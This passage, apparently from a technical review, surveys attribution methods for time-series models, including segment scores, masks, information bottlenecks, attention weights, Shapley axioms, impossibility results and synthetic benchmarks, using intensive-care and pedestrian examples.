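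TIMING's scores lack completeness. In the example with F = x₁x₂, suppose x₂ stays intact in half of the random choices. Then x₁ scores 6 when x₂ stays at 3 and 3 when both shrink, for an average of 4.5. By the same calculation x₂ also scores 4.5, so the total is 9 instead of 6. The scores can rank the readings, but they can't show that one hour accounts for 25 of a patient's 40 percentage points of risk. They also still apply to single readings, because the segments only affect the path. In a removal test on the hospital records, keeping segments intact did about 3 percent better than keeping scattered readings intact, a difference smaller than the standard error of either result.

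Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InteDisUX*, use gradients to score the segments themselves. A segment's score is the sum of the Integrated Gradients of its readings:

SIG(s) = Σ IGₜ, summed over all time steps t in s

Completeness holds for any segmentation, and two segments can be merged by adding their scores, without querying the model again. However, opposite effects within a segment can cancel out, as they can when TimeSHAP merges old events.

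InteDisUX starts with many short segments of equal length and tries merging each pair of neighbors. The discrimination gain of a merger is the increase in the average distance between the shapes of adjacent segments. The faithfulness gain is the increase in how far the model's confidence in the correct category falls when the method reverses the most important segment. Among the mergers for which neither gain is negative, InteDisUX picks the one with the highest discrimination gain, and it stops when no such merger is left.

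This is the first of the segmentation rules so far to take the model's behavior into account, and the number of segments can differ between series. Tran and colleagues found that the number varied for daily pedestrian counts in Melbourne's Chinatown, which depend on the day's events, but hardly at all for outlines of hands. They also criticize LIMESegment, which always used three segments in their tests. Three segments allow only eight on/off patterns, so most of LIMESegment's 100 samples are duplicates.

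The faithfulness gain has two weaknesses. First, it requires the correct category, which nobody knows when an alarm sounds, and when the model is wrong, its confidence in that category is not what needs explaining. Second, Tran and colleagues also used the gain as one of two measures to compare their method with its rivals, so a good result on it is weak evidence for the method.

### Scoring a shift in the prediction

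Integrated Gradients explains the level of a prediction, whereas FIT, the method of Tonekaboni and colleagues, explains changes in it. FIT measures a change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The score of the new readings in a set of channels S is

I(S, t) = KL(pₜ‖pₜ₋₁) − KL(pₜ‖pₛ)

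where pₜ is the model's prediction with all new readings, pₜ₋₁ is its previous prediction, and pₛ is its prediction when only the new readings in S are known.

Suppose the risk rises from 20 to 80 percent between 3:10 and 3:15. The first term is then 0.83. If the new blood pressure alone would have brought the risk to 60 percent, the second term is 0.09, and blood pressure scores 0.83 − 0.09 = 0.74. If the new lactate value alone would have brought the risk to 30 percent, lactate scores 0.30. If the new temperature alone would have lowered the risk to 10 percent, temperature scores −0.53.

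FIT has to fill in the other channels to find out what the model would predict from the blood pressure alone. It trains a second network to estimate the distribution of the next readings from the past ones, draws values consistent with the new blood pressure, and averages the model's predictions over them. These inputs are more realistic than zeros. But if the model uses only systolic pressure, a new diastolic reading can still get a high score, because it helps the second network estimate the systolic one. Chen and colleagues would call FIT true to the data rather than true to the model.

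FIT can score a whole panel of blood tests together, but only at one time step, and it compares predictions only at that time step. If a lactate result arrives at 3:00 and the model raises the risk at 3:30, FIT looks for the cause among the readings from 3:30. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, designed WinIT for such delays. They first measure how much the prediction at time b changes when generated values replace everything in channel S from time a to time b. They write this change as i(S, a, b) and then take a difference:

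I(S, a, b) = i(S, a, b) − i(S, a + 1, b)

In the lactate example, replacing the channel from 3:00 onward removes the new result and its copies, and the risk at 3:30 might change by 0.30. If the replacement begins at 3:05, the generator has already received the 3:00 result and fills in similar values, so the risk might change by only 0.05. Subtracting the two changes gives the 3:00 reading a score of 0.25 and solves the problem of copied values. Each i(S, a, b) is also a segment score, but only for segments that end at the time of the prediction.

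WinIT then averages a reading's scores over the predictions in a window that starts with the reading. In Leung and colleagues' synthetic tests, the window was ten time steps, which would be 50 minutes in the Bern data. Averaging is suited to finding which readings mattered over a whole stay. The unaveraged scores are better for explaining one particular alarm, because a reading that mattered for only one of ten predictions loses nine tenths of its score when averaged. At the bedside, the averages also cover different numbers of predictions, because the newest reading has influenced only one so far, while older readings have a full window of them.

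### Learning which readings to keep

Instead of removing parts one after another, a method can search for a small part of the series that is enough to preserve the prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, do this with a mask, which assigns every reading a number m between 0 and 1. Readings with m = 1 stay as they are, and readings with lower values fade into their surroundings:

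x̃ₜ = mₜxₜ + (1 − mₜ)μₜ

where μₜ is the average of the readings around time t in the same channel. The method, called Dynamask, starts from an initial mask and adjusts it by gradient descent, which means many small steps in the direction that lowers

E(m) + λₐ‖sort(m) − rₐ‖² + λ_c Σ|mₜ₊₁ − mₜ|

E(m) measures how far the prediction moves from the original one. The other two terms are penalties, and λₐ and λ_c set their strength.

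The size penalty controls how much of the series the mask keeps. The user chooses a fraction a, and the penalty compares the sorted mask with rₐ, a list of zeros followed by ones, where the ones make up that fraction. For twelve hourly readings and a = 0.25, rₐ contains nine zeros and three ones. The penalty is lowest when the mask fully keeps three readings and fully hides the other nine, which also makes the result easy to read. To find the smallest sufficient part, the user can raise a until the error falls below a chosen threshold. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result an extremal mask.

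The jump penalty favors continuous segments over scattered readings. A mask that keeps three consecutive readings in the middle of the series jumps twice, once up and once down, and has a penalty of 2. A mask that keeps three isolated readings jumps six times and has a penalty of 6. The boundaries can fall anywhere, so there is no need to divide the series into segments beforehand. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe the penalty as reflecting a prior belief or the user's preference. If a model relies on three isolated readings, a strong jump penalty can still produce one continuous segment, so a continuous segment is not evidence that the model relies on consecutive readings.

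The replacement values also limit what Dynamask can detect. Local averages remove spikes but leave slow changes almost untouched. If a patient's blood pressure has been 55 for six hours, the average around almost any time step is also 55. If the pressure falls steadily, averaging the readings before and after each moment reproduces the fall. ShapeX's straight lines have the same flaw. In data with many repeated values, such as the Bern records, most of the repeated readings would be replaced by themselves, so Dynamask could mask the decisive readings without changing the model's prediction.

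Mask values are unsigned and don't correspond to percentage points of risk. A value of 0.9 means that the search ended with most of that reading kept. The main advantage of masks is that they mark fewer inputs as important. In a synthetic test in which a third of the inputs mattered, Dynamask gave 32 percent of inputs a rescaled score above 0.5, the cutoff for counting as important, while Integrated Gradients gave 87 percent a score above it.

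Despite its name, ExtremalMask, which Enguehard published in 2023, is a separate method. It learns the replacement values together with the mask, so the user doesn't have to choose between zeros and averages. The risk is that the learned values may themselves contain evidence for the original prediction. *TIMING* reports that methods that learn masks also tend to give a score of zero to readings that lowered the prediction. An explanation of a predicted 40 percent risk might then omit the stable kidney function that kept it from being 70 percent.

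### Keeping as little information as possible

Mask methods balance the size of the selection against the error in the prediction. Information-bottleneck methods put this trade-off in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The best explanation X′ of a series X with prediction Y is the one that minimizes

I(X; X′) − αI(X′; Y)

It keeps as little of the series as possible but as much as possible of what determines the prediction, and α sets the balance.

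TimeX (Queen and colleagues, 2023) trained a more interpretable network to mimic the original model. TimeX++ (2024) added the information bottleneck, which was meant to make explanations resemble real data and keep the predicted category. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) extended TimeX++ to counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that would have led to a different prediction.

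Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for long series, so Zheng and colleagues replace it with quantities they can compute. One network, the extractor, reads the series and gives each reading a probability π of being kept. It pays a penalty for jumps between neighboring time steps, as in Dynamask, and a second penalty of

Σ [π log(π/r) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − r))]

where r is a target set in advance. A random draw based on π then decides which readings to keep, and values drawn from the dataset fill the gaps. A second network, the generator, smooths the result into a realistic series. Training adjusts both networks until the model being explained makes the same prediction for the new series as for the original.

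The second penalty is lowest when every π equals r. For importance scores the default r is 0.5, so the penalty alone would have every reading kept with a probability of one half. Zheng and colleagues present the penalty as a way to keep the explanation small, but it favors small explanations only when r is lower, such as the 0.1 they use for counterfactuals. The generator also receives the full series along with the mask, so it could leak hidden readings into the new series. A penalty on the new series' distance from the masked version discourages this but does not rule it out.

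To produce a counterfactual, the generator may change the series only where the mask allows. If the mask covers the last two hours of blood pressure, the result might show what pressure would have kept the model from raising the alarm. Because of this restriction, the method sometimes fails to reach the intended category. On heartbeat recordings, it succeeded in 85 percent of cases while changing about 8 percent of the readings. Two older methods always succeeded, but changed 70 and 100 percent of the readings.

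Dynamask fits a new mask for every prediction, while a trained extractor processes a new series in one pass. That speed would help when explaining the 2,016 predictions in a patient's week. But the extractor learned from a whole dataset what usually affects the model's predictions, so it can be wrong about an unusual patient.

These methods still give each reading its own number and use penalties to encourage continuity. *TimeSeg*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2026, makes contiguous segments the definition of an explanation. The task is to choose the segments s₁, …, s_K that together have the most mutual information with the prediction. Since the number of possible combinations is enormous, the method selects segments one after another. It learns how to select them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and adjusts its strategy according to the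 reward they bring. A standard identity of information theory shows why a step-by-step choice can serve a joint goal:

I(Y; s₁, s₂) = I(Y; s₁) + I(Y; s₂ | s₁)

The last term is what the second segment adds once the first is known.

Maximizing joint information gives different results from scoring each segment separately. Suppose again that either segment B or segment C alone is enough for a risk of 0.8. Each then has a Shapley value of 0.35. A method that maximizes joint information must limit the size of its selection, because the whole series always carries the most information. Once B is selected, C adds nothing, so there is no reason to include it. A clinician who sees only B highlighted might treat the low blood pressure and expect the alarm to stop, but the lactate value in C would keep it going.

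### Attention weights

All the methods so far explain a finished model from outside. Some networks contain numbers that look like importance scores already. An attention layer summarizes a series as a weighted average,

c = Σ αₜhₜ

where hₜ is the network's internal description of time step t, and the weights αₜ are positive and add up to 1. The network computes the weights from the input and bases its prediction on c. RETAIN, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2016 for patients' records, has one set of weights for hospital visits and another for the measurements within each visit. It's tempting to interpret a visit with a weight of 0.6 as 60 percent of the reason for the prediction.

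Jain and Wallace disputed this interpretation in *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019). In experiments mainly on text, they found that very different weights often led to almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. They pointed out that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each prediction, whereas the weights in a working model can't vary freely because the network computes them from the input. Finding another set of weights also doesn't show that the actual ones are misleading, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different weights, the results depended on the dataset.

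Attention weights require particular caution in time series. If a lactate value appears 48 times in a row, the internal descriptions of those time steps may be almost identical, and the network can move weight from one to another while barely changing the average. In many networks, hₜ also contains information from earlier time steps, so a high weight at 3:30 may reflect a reading from 3:00. A high weight also has little effect if the later layers don't use what hₜ contains.

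Newer evidence goes against using attention weights alone. In *TimeSliver*'s tests on four artificial datasets, the weights from a Transformer, a type of network built around attention, located the informative time steps no better than random scores. Multiplying the weights by gradients, which accounts for how the rest of the network uses them, worked far better. So attention weights appear to be useful for scoring importance only when combined with information about the layers that follow.

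### Contributions that add up inside the model

TimeSliver is a classifier whose architecture is meant to avoid this problem. It slides a window along the series and describes each position k in two ways. The first description, Z, records the share of time each channel spends in each of several value bands. If blood pressure is in the lowest band for seven of ten time steps, the entry for that band is 0.7. The second description, Q, consists of features that a small neural network learns during training. TimeSliver multiplies the two and adds up the results over all windows:

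Pᵢⱼ = Σₖ ZₖᵢQₖⱼ

Before conversion into a probability, the output for a category is a weighted sum of the entries of P, so window k contributes Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼZₖᵢQₖⱼ, where wᵢⱼ are the category's weights. The sum of these contributions plus a constant equals the output exactly, and computing them requires no replacement values.

TimeSliver rescales these contributions before reporting them as scores. For each entry of P, it separates positive from negative contributions and divides each group by its largest member, so that windows with large but irrelevant values don't dominate. Suppose two windows contribute 4 and 2 through one entry and 0.1 and 0.2 through another, and both entries have a weight of 1. After the division, the first entry gives them 1 and 0.5, and the second gives them 0.5 and 1. Both windows therefore score 1.5, although the first raised the output almost twice as much, by 4.1 compared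 with 2.2. The undivided contributions would give an accident investigator a better record of what the model calculated.

### The case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that post-hoc explanation is the wrong approach for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She reasoned that an explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because it could then replace the model. So it must be wrong about some cases, and users can't tell which ones. Even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. A highlighted hour of blood pressure shows where the relevant data are, but not how the model used them. A hospital that uses both a model and an explanation method also has two systems that can fail.

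Rudin also rejected the common assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. In her best-known example, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offenses predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system whose formula is secret. She proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for such decisions when an interpretable one performs equally well.

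The strongest reply to her argument about accuracy is that it works best for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or the number of previous offenses. A raw series has no such columns. Someone has to turn 2,016 blood pressure readings into features such as "lowest value in the past hour", and a network may find useful patterns that nobody thought to define. TimeSliver's results show that the accuracy gap need not be large, but that it depends on the data. Its average accuracy on 26 public datasets was 75.6 percent, slightly above the 74.3 percent of its two best competitors. On the audio datasets it reached 55.2 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for the best competitor.

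Built-in scores also don't necessarily make a model interpretable in Rudin's sense. TimeSliver's Z has a clear meaning, but Q comes from a neural network and its features have no names. A developer can establish that the window from 2:00 to 2:50 contributed 4.1 to the output without learning whether the model responded to the drop, its speed or sensor noise. Built-in contributions address Rudin's objection that explanations may not match the model, but they still give too little information, which is also her complaint about highlighted data.

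Models based on named concepts address both objections more directly. Such a model first estimates quantities that experts recognize, such as whether a patient has tachycardia, and then predicts the outcome only from those. *TimeSliver* notes that this usually requires experts to label the concepts throughout the training data, which is often impractical in high-stakes settings. A concept-based model also can't explain a different model that a hospital already uses. Switching to the concept-based model would change the predictions as well as the explanations, and the hospital would have to validate the new model from the beginning.

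## What the mathematics guarantees and rules out

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have mathematical guarantees that most other attribution methods lack. Both satisfy axioms, which are properties that a reasonable way of dividing a prediction among its inputs should have. Readers of importance scores tend to draw more conclusions than these axioms support.

### What the axioms allow a user to infer

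Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, lists four axioms and says that only Shapley values satisfy all four. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, list five axioms for Integrated Gradients. Some axioms appear in both lists, sometimes under different names. The inferences below hold for exact scores computed with the same replacement values.

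| Axiom | Guarantee | What a user may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, or efficiency (both methods) | The scores add up to the prediction minus the prediction on replacement values | Nothing is missing from the total |
| Sensitivity, or dummy (both) | A part that never affects the prediction scores zero | A part with a nonzero score affects the prediction in at least some circumstances |
| Linearity, or additivity (both) | The scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores | The scores for an average of five models are the averages of the five sets |
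| Symmetry (Shapley values) | Two parts with the same effect in every combination score the same | Parts with different scores differ in effect in some combination |
| Symmetry (Integrated Gradients) | Two inputs that the model treats interchangeably score the same if their actual and replacement values match | Inputs with different scores differ in their values or in how the model treats them |
| Implementation invariance (Integrated Gradients) | Two models with identical predictions for every input have identical scores | Two models with different scores disagree on some input |

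The two versions of symmetry explain why the methods gave different scores for F = x₁x₂². F is zero when either input is set to zero, so adding either input to the same combination has the same effect, and their Shapley values must be equal (9 and 9). But F squares only x₂, so swapping the inputs' values can change F, and Integrated Gradients can give them 6 and 12. The mathematics doesn't determine which version a clinician should prefer.

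A segment can have a score of zero and still affect the prediction. Suppose segment A raises a patient's predicted risk by 20 points when it is added before segment B and lowers it by 20 points when it is added after B. These effects average to a Shapley value of zero, although A changes the prediction in both orders.

For Shapley values, the axioms also apply to the predictions on partly overwritten series rather than to the model. Suppose a model adds a patient's heart rates at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m., and both are 100. If the replacement values are 70 for the night and 85 for the day, the scores are 30 and 15, even though the model treats the two readings alike. Janzing and colleagues discuss a similar case and find the result sensible, because the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction.

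### Scores depend on the cut

Suppose a prediction rises by 1 only when segments A, B and C are all present. Symmetry requires equal scores and completeness requires a total of 1, so each segment scores 1/3. If the segmentation merges A and B, the same axioms give the merged segment and C 1/2 each, so C's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although the model and the data are the same.

The merger can also change the rankings. A fourth segment that adds 0.4 regardless of the others scores 0.4 both before and after the merger, but its rank falls from first to last.

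A channel's share of the total also depends on how many segments it is cut into. Suppose an alarm requires all of a patient's blood pressure readings and one lactate result. If the blood pressure is one segment, it and the lactate result each score 1/2. If it is cut into eleven segments, the segments score 11/12 in total and the lactate result scores only 1/12. Change-point segmentation cuts a channel more often if its readings change a lot, so in cases like this the channel gets more of the total for reasons unrelated to the model.

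Integrated Gradients avoids this problem because merging two segments only adds their scores. For F = abc, with each input going from 0 to 1, the scores are 1/3 each, and merging the first two segments gives 2/3 and 1/3. Shapley values also add this way when the segments' effects are additive, as in the autoregressive models that Villani and colleagues analyzed. So if a segment's exact Shapley value changes when the rest of the series is cut differently, its effect must depend on the other segments. Computing Shapley values for two or three segmentations is a simple way to find such interactions.

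Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They ask researchers to report the choices behind their scores, such as how they define an absent input and what they compare the prediction with. For time series, researchers should also report how they divided the series into segments.

### A score need not predict the model's response

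A clinician who sees that low blood pressure added 25 points to a patient's risk may conclude that the estimate would fall if the pressure rose slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods do not support this conclusion in general. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of functions of one input each, it gives every input the score that input would get from its own function alone.

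For example, suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure alone. The patient's pressure is 60, the replacement value is 80, and the predicted risks at these two values are 40 and 15 percent. Completeness then requires a score of 25 percentage points. The predicted risk might fall steadily between 60 and 80, or it might first rise to 50 percent at a pressure of 65 and then fall. Raising the pressure to 65 would lower the predicted risk in the first case and raise it in the second, but the score is the same in both.

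The general proof assumes that at least some replacement values lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It also assumes that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to combine any behavior inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any score and any behavior near the actual value, the family contains a model with both.

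Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of behavior, such as a rising and a falling prediction. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's chances of being right about each kind, for the least favorable model of that kind. For any such test,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Flipping a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the scores aren't guaranteed to do better than guessing. The result also applies to groups of inputs, and therefore to segments. It doesn't cover TIMING or Dynamask, which lack completeness, but that isn't evidence that their scores predict the model's response.

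A worst-case guarantee doesn't show how often scores mislead in practice. For a simple family of random polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the score's sign gives the wrong direction for the model's response between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and changed one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the datasets contained time series, so the experiments don't show how often segment scores would mislead a clinician.

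The scores still correctly measure a different quantity. In the example, 25 points is the difference between the predictions at 60 and 80, and the prediction at 65 can't be inferred from it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no importance ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated, and includes a computer-checked proof. For example, several measures of blood pressure rise and fall together, and two equally accurate networks may each rely on a different one. If a hospital replaces one network with the other, a ranking that is faithful to each has to change. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one network or leave the two measures unranked. A hospital that sees the ranking change after retraining therefore can't conclude that the new model is worse.

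### Different axioms and narrower questions

One response to these results is to change the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive. They show that for smooth models, any method that satisfies these two axioms and linearity gives

φᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + remainder

where x′ᵢ is the replacement value. The scores are therefore close to a gradient multiplied by a distance, whatever the method's name, as long as the remainder is small. It is zero for a weighted sum. For other models, its upper limit grows with the curvature of the model and the number of inputs, so the result says little about a curved model with 465,696 inputs.

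Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity and build the scores from very simple functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version, for two inputs between 0 and 1, the score of the first input is

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

This is the average prediction over all values of the second input. Computing it for several values of x₁ shows how the average prediction responds to that input. But the scores no longer divide a patient's risk among its sources, and the average can include combinations of values that never occur.

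Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing one input by up to δ can change the prediction by at least ε. If the prediction never changes more than L times as fast as the input, n random queries detect such an effect with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report one that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92 percent. Checking ten inputs together takes about 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially. Direct testing is therefore practical for a question about one vital sign, but not for a search through every combination of readings in a patient's week.

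Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested three models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data. They took records of survivors with healthy readings and moved one vital sign at a time through its observed range, keeping it near each chosen level for all 48 hours. One network's estimated risk of death hardly changed when breathing was dangerously slow. When breathing was dangerously fast, its estimate averaged 5 percent, below the alarm threshold of 22 percent. The three models recognized only 22 to 38 percent of the cases with one critical vital sign.

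These results reveal faults that a developer can act on, and finding them did not require importance scores. But direct tests only cover what someone thinks to check, and importance scores can help people decide what to check. The tests may also use inputs that no real patient would produce, such as two days of barely breathing while every other reading stays healthy.

### The dispute over replacement values

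Attribution methods have the same problem with unrealistic inputs whenever they overwrite a segment. Chen and colleagues' true-to-the-model scores use marginal replacement, which draws the new values without regard to the readings that remain. Their true-to-the-data scores use conditional replacement, which draws values that fit those readings. If S is the set of segments that keep their readings, the two predictions are

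marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where E is an average over the data. The two are guaranteed to agree only when the segments are independent of each other, which Villani and colleagues describe as an exception in time series.

Marginal replacement can create impossible series. It may splice an hour of blood pressure near 120 from one patient after an hour near 55 from another, or move a pedestrian to a different street for half a second. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also describes a more extreme version that draws every input separately, which would turn a smooth walk into random jumps. The analysts in that study rated this version the clearest, so explanations can evidently seem clear even when the method queries the model on unrealistic data.

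Conditional replacement can give credit to inputs that the model ignores. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The two inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Marginal replacement gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. Conditional replacement gives each 0.25, because knowing x₂ is enough to know x₁.

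The effect is large in data with repeated values. Suppose a lactate result appears at 48 consecutive time steps and the model uses only the last one. Marginal replacement gives the whole score to that time step, while conditional replacement gives each copy 1/48 of it. A developer looking at the conditional scores would think that the model uses four hours of data. Putting all the copies in one segment avoids this problem, but correlated channels can still share credit.

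Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement by distinguishing a quantity in the world from the number a program receives. Changing one input number does not change the others, so drawing its replacement without regard to the others correctly represents the change. Rozenfeld adds that, for two inputs, conditional scores average the scores under two contradictory assumptions, that the first input influences the second and that the second influences the first. He considers impossible inputs a practical problem that better data or models can reduce.

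Other papers give more weight to that problem. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) warns that marginal replacement can make correlated inputs look more important than they are, and develops a conditional measure. Researchers also disagree about which approach is usual. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* called the marginal approach dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* described the conditional one as standard.

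The case for marginal replacement is stronger when the goal is to find faults in a model, because a conditional score can be high for an input the model does not use. Marginal scores can still mislead when the altered series are impossible.

Sometimes a part can be removed without creating an impossible input. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) studied models that forecast the movements of several people or vehicles. To remove a neighbor, they cut its connection to the person whose path the model forecasts, which leaves an ordinary scene with one fewer road user. Half a second of that person's own path can't be removed this way. To remove the person's entire past path, they replaced it with a motionless one. They also scored the effect on the forecast's error instead of on the forecast itself, so a high score means that a neighbor's movements made the forecast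 more accurate, not that they pushed the predicted path to one side.

### Properties that belong to no single segment

Even with suitable replacement values, a segment score can only assign importance to a stretch of time in one or more channels. A model's prediction may depend on properties of the series that aren't located in any particular stretch.

Frequency is the clearest example of a pattern that scores for time steps explain poorly. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) built a small network by hand to separate waves of about 1 cycle per second from waves of about 4. One filter passes slow waves and the other passes fast waves, so the correct explanation is known. Integrated Gradients highlighted time steps at regular intervals along each wave, which gave little idea of what the network did. The paper cites similar experimental results from Schröder and colleagues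 for other categories defined by hidden structure. *FLEXtime* (2024) makes the same point about a category defined by two frequencies, and learns a mask over frequency bands instead of time steps.

Kechris and colleagues' method, Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, first describes the series in other terms, z = T(x), such as the strengths of its frequencies. T must be reversible, so that T⁻¹ turns the description back into a series for the model. For descriptions made up of ordinary real numbers, the score of component i is

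(zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(T⁻¹(z′ + α(z − z′)))/∂zᵢ dα

where z′ describes the replacement series. Completeness still holds, and the model doesn't need retraining. In the network built by hand, the whole score went to the frequency that the active filter let through.

The method was then applied to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. For an accurate estimate, the highest scores went to the frequency of the heartbeat and twice that frequency. For an estimate that was wrong by 27 beats per minute, the highest scores went to frequencies unrelated to the heart, which suggests that the network had followed interference such as arm movements. Removing the top 3 percent of frequency components changed the estimates by an average of 66 beats per minute, compared with 10 for the top 3 percent of time steps. This comparison favors frequencies, because removing one changes the whole series,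 while a missing time step can often be inferred from its neighbors.

Slow trends are also hard to capture, because overwriting any one hour of a week-long decline barely changes the decline. Kechris and colleagues separated the input of a forecasting model into a trend and a repeating seasonal pattern and scored each. In a long-range forecast, the model underestimated the trend's contribution by 21 percent but was only 5 percent off for the seasonal pattern. A developer would learn that the trend needs attention, which scores for individual weeks could not show.

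Spacing is the time between events or measurements. Some models that Pias and colleagues tested receive the number of measurements as an input, and others receive a marker that distinguishes real readings from filled-in ones. If a method overwrites the readings but not the markers, the model still receives information about how often staff took measurements. To test whether spacing matters, a developer has to move or delete measurements instead of changing their values.

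Testing whether the order of events matters requires a different change to the input. Suppose a model raises an alarm only when a drop in blood pressure comes before a rise in lactate. Overwriting either event stops the alarm, so both get high scores, but the scores don't show that the order mattered. Swapping the two events and running the model again would show this.

Interactions between distant segments disappear when a method divides their joint effect. Three very different models can give segments A and B the same Shapley values:

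| What raises the prediction | Only A kept | Only B kept | Both kept | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 each | +1 |
| Either A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 each | −1 |
| A and B separately | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 each | 0 |

The last column is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), where v(neither), the prediction with neither segment, is 0. This value distinguishes the models and takes only four queries per pair to compute. But the 168 hour-long segments of a patient's week form 14,028 pairs, and more complex patterns can involve three or more segments, so a developer usually has to decide in advance which interactions to check.

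Scores for concepts could bring these explanations closer to what experts look for. To explain a network that detects epileptic seizures, Kechris and colleagues separated recordings of brain activity into statistically independent sources. In one recording, the source with most of the epileptic activity scored highest, and those containing muscle interference scored close to zero. Keeping only the highest-scoring source changed the predicted probability of a seizure by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random source. But the sources have no labels, so an expert still has to recognize which one is epileptic.

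All these alternatives require someone to choose the right description of the series. In Kechris and colleagues' comparisons, the best choice differed between datasets, and they warn that a poor choice can produce a clean but misleading picture. Frequencies also have no location in time, so they may show that an irregular rhythm caused an alarm but not when the rhythm began. A clinician would still need the time segments for that.

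### Why a score is not a cause in the patient or on the road

Janzing and colleagues use causal language only for the relation between a program's inputs and its output. A score of 25 points for low blood pressure describes how the prediction changes when someone changes the input numbers. Giving the patient a drug that raises her blood pressure is a different intervention, which may also change her heart rate and treatment record. The model may use both, so the new prediction can differ from what the score suggests. The model's calculations also can't establish whether the drug makes her better off.

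*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which inputs influence which others to separate an input's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other inputs. This knowledge must come from outside the model. If it is correct, the scores can account for the expected change in heart rate after a change in blood pressure, but they still explain the prediction, not the patient's outcome.

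A forecast of a pedestrian's path may depend heavily on the segment in which she slows down near the curb. A high importance score for that segment doesn't show that slowing down causes people to stop, since an approaching car may cause both. If the self-driving car brakes because of a forecast that she will cross, she may change her path in response. Predicting that response requires evidence about how pedestrians react to cars.

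## Tests of whether the scores match the model

Researchers use two kinds of test to study how well an attribution method works on a particular network, because mathematical guarantees don't establish this. In a synthetic test, they plant an informative segment in artificial data, train a model to recognize it, and check whether the segment gets high scores. In a removal test, they overwrite the parts of a series with high or low scores and measure how the prediction changes. Removal tests also work on real data, where nobody knows in advance which segments matter.

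### Planted patterns

To compare scores with a planted segment, researchers count every reading whose score is above some cutoff as important. Precision is the share of these readings that lie in the planted segment, and recall is the share of the planted segment that they cover. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the two over all cutoffs. It is 1 if every reading in the planted segment scores higher than every reading outside it. For random scores, it is roughly the fraction of the series that the planted segment takes up.

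*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) was an early large comparison of this kind. It used artificial series with 50 channels and 50 time steps, in which a block of readings distinguished the two categories. The ten attribution methods usually found the right time steps but gave nearly every channel at those steps a high score. In intensive care, such scores would show when a patient got worse but not which measurement revealed it.

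Their remedy was to score time steps and channels separately. They overwrote a whole time step and measured how much all the scores changed. They then did the same for each channel at the time steps that mattered most, and multiplied the two results. With plain gradients on one type of network, this raised the area from 0.33 to 0.40 for a block in a fixed position and from 0.23 to 0.34 for a block that moved. The rescaled scores were still far from perfect, and they took much more computation.

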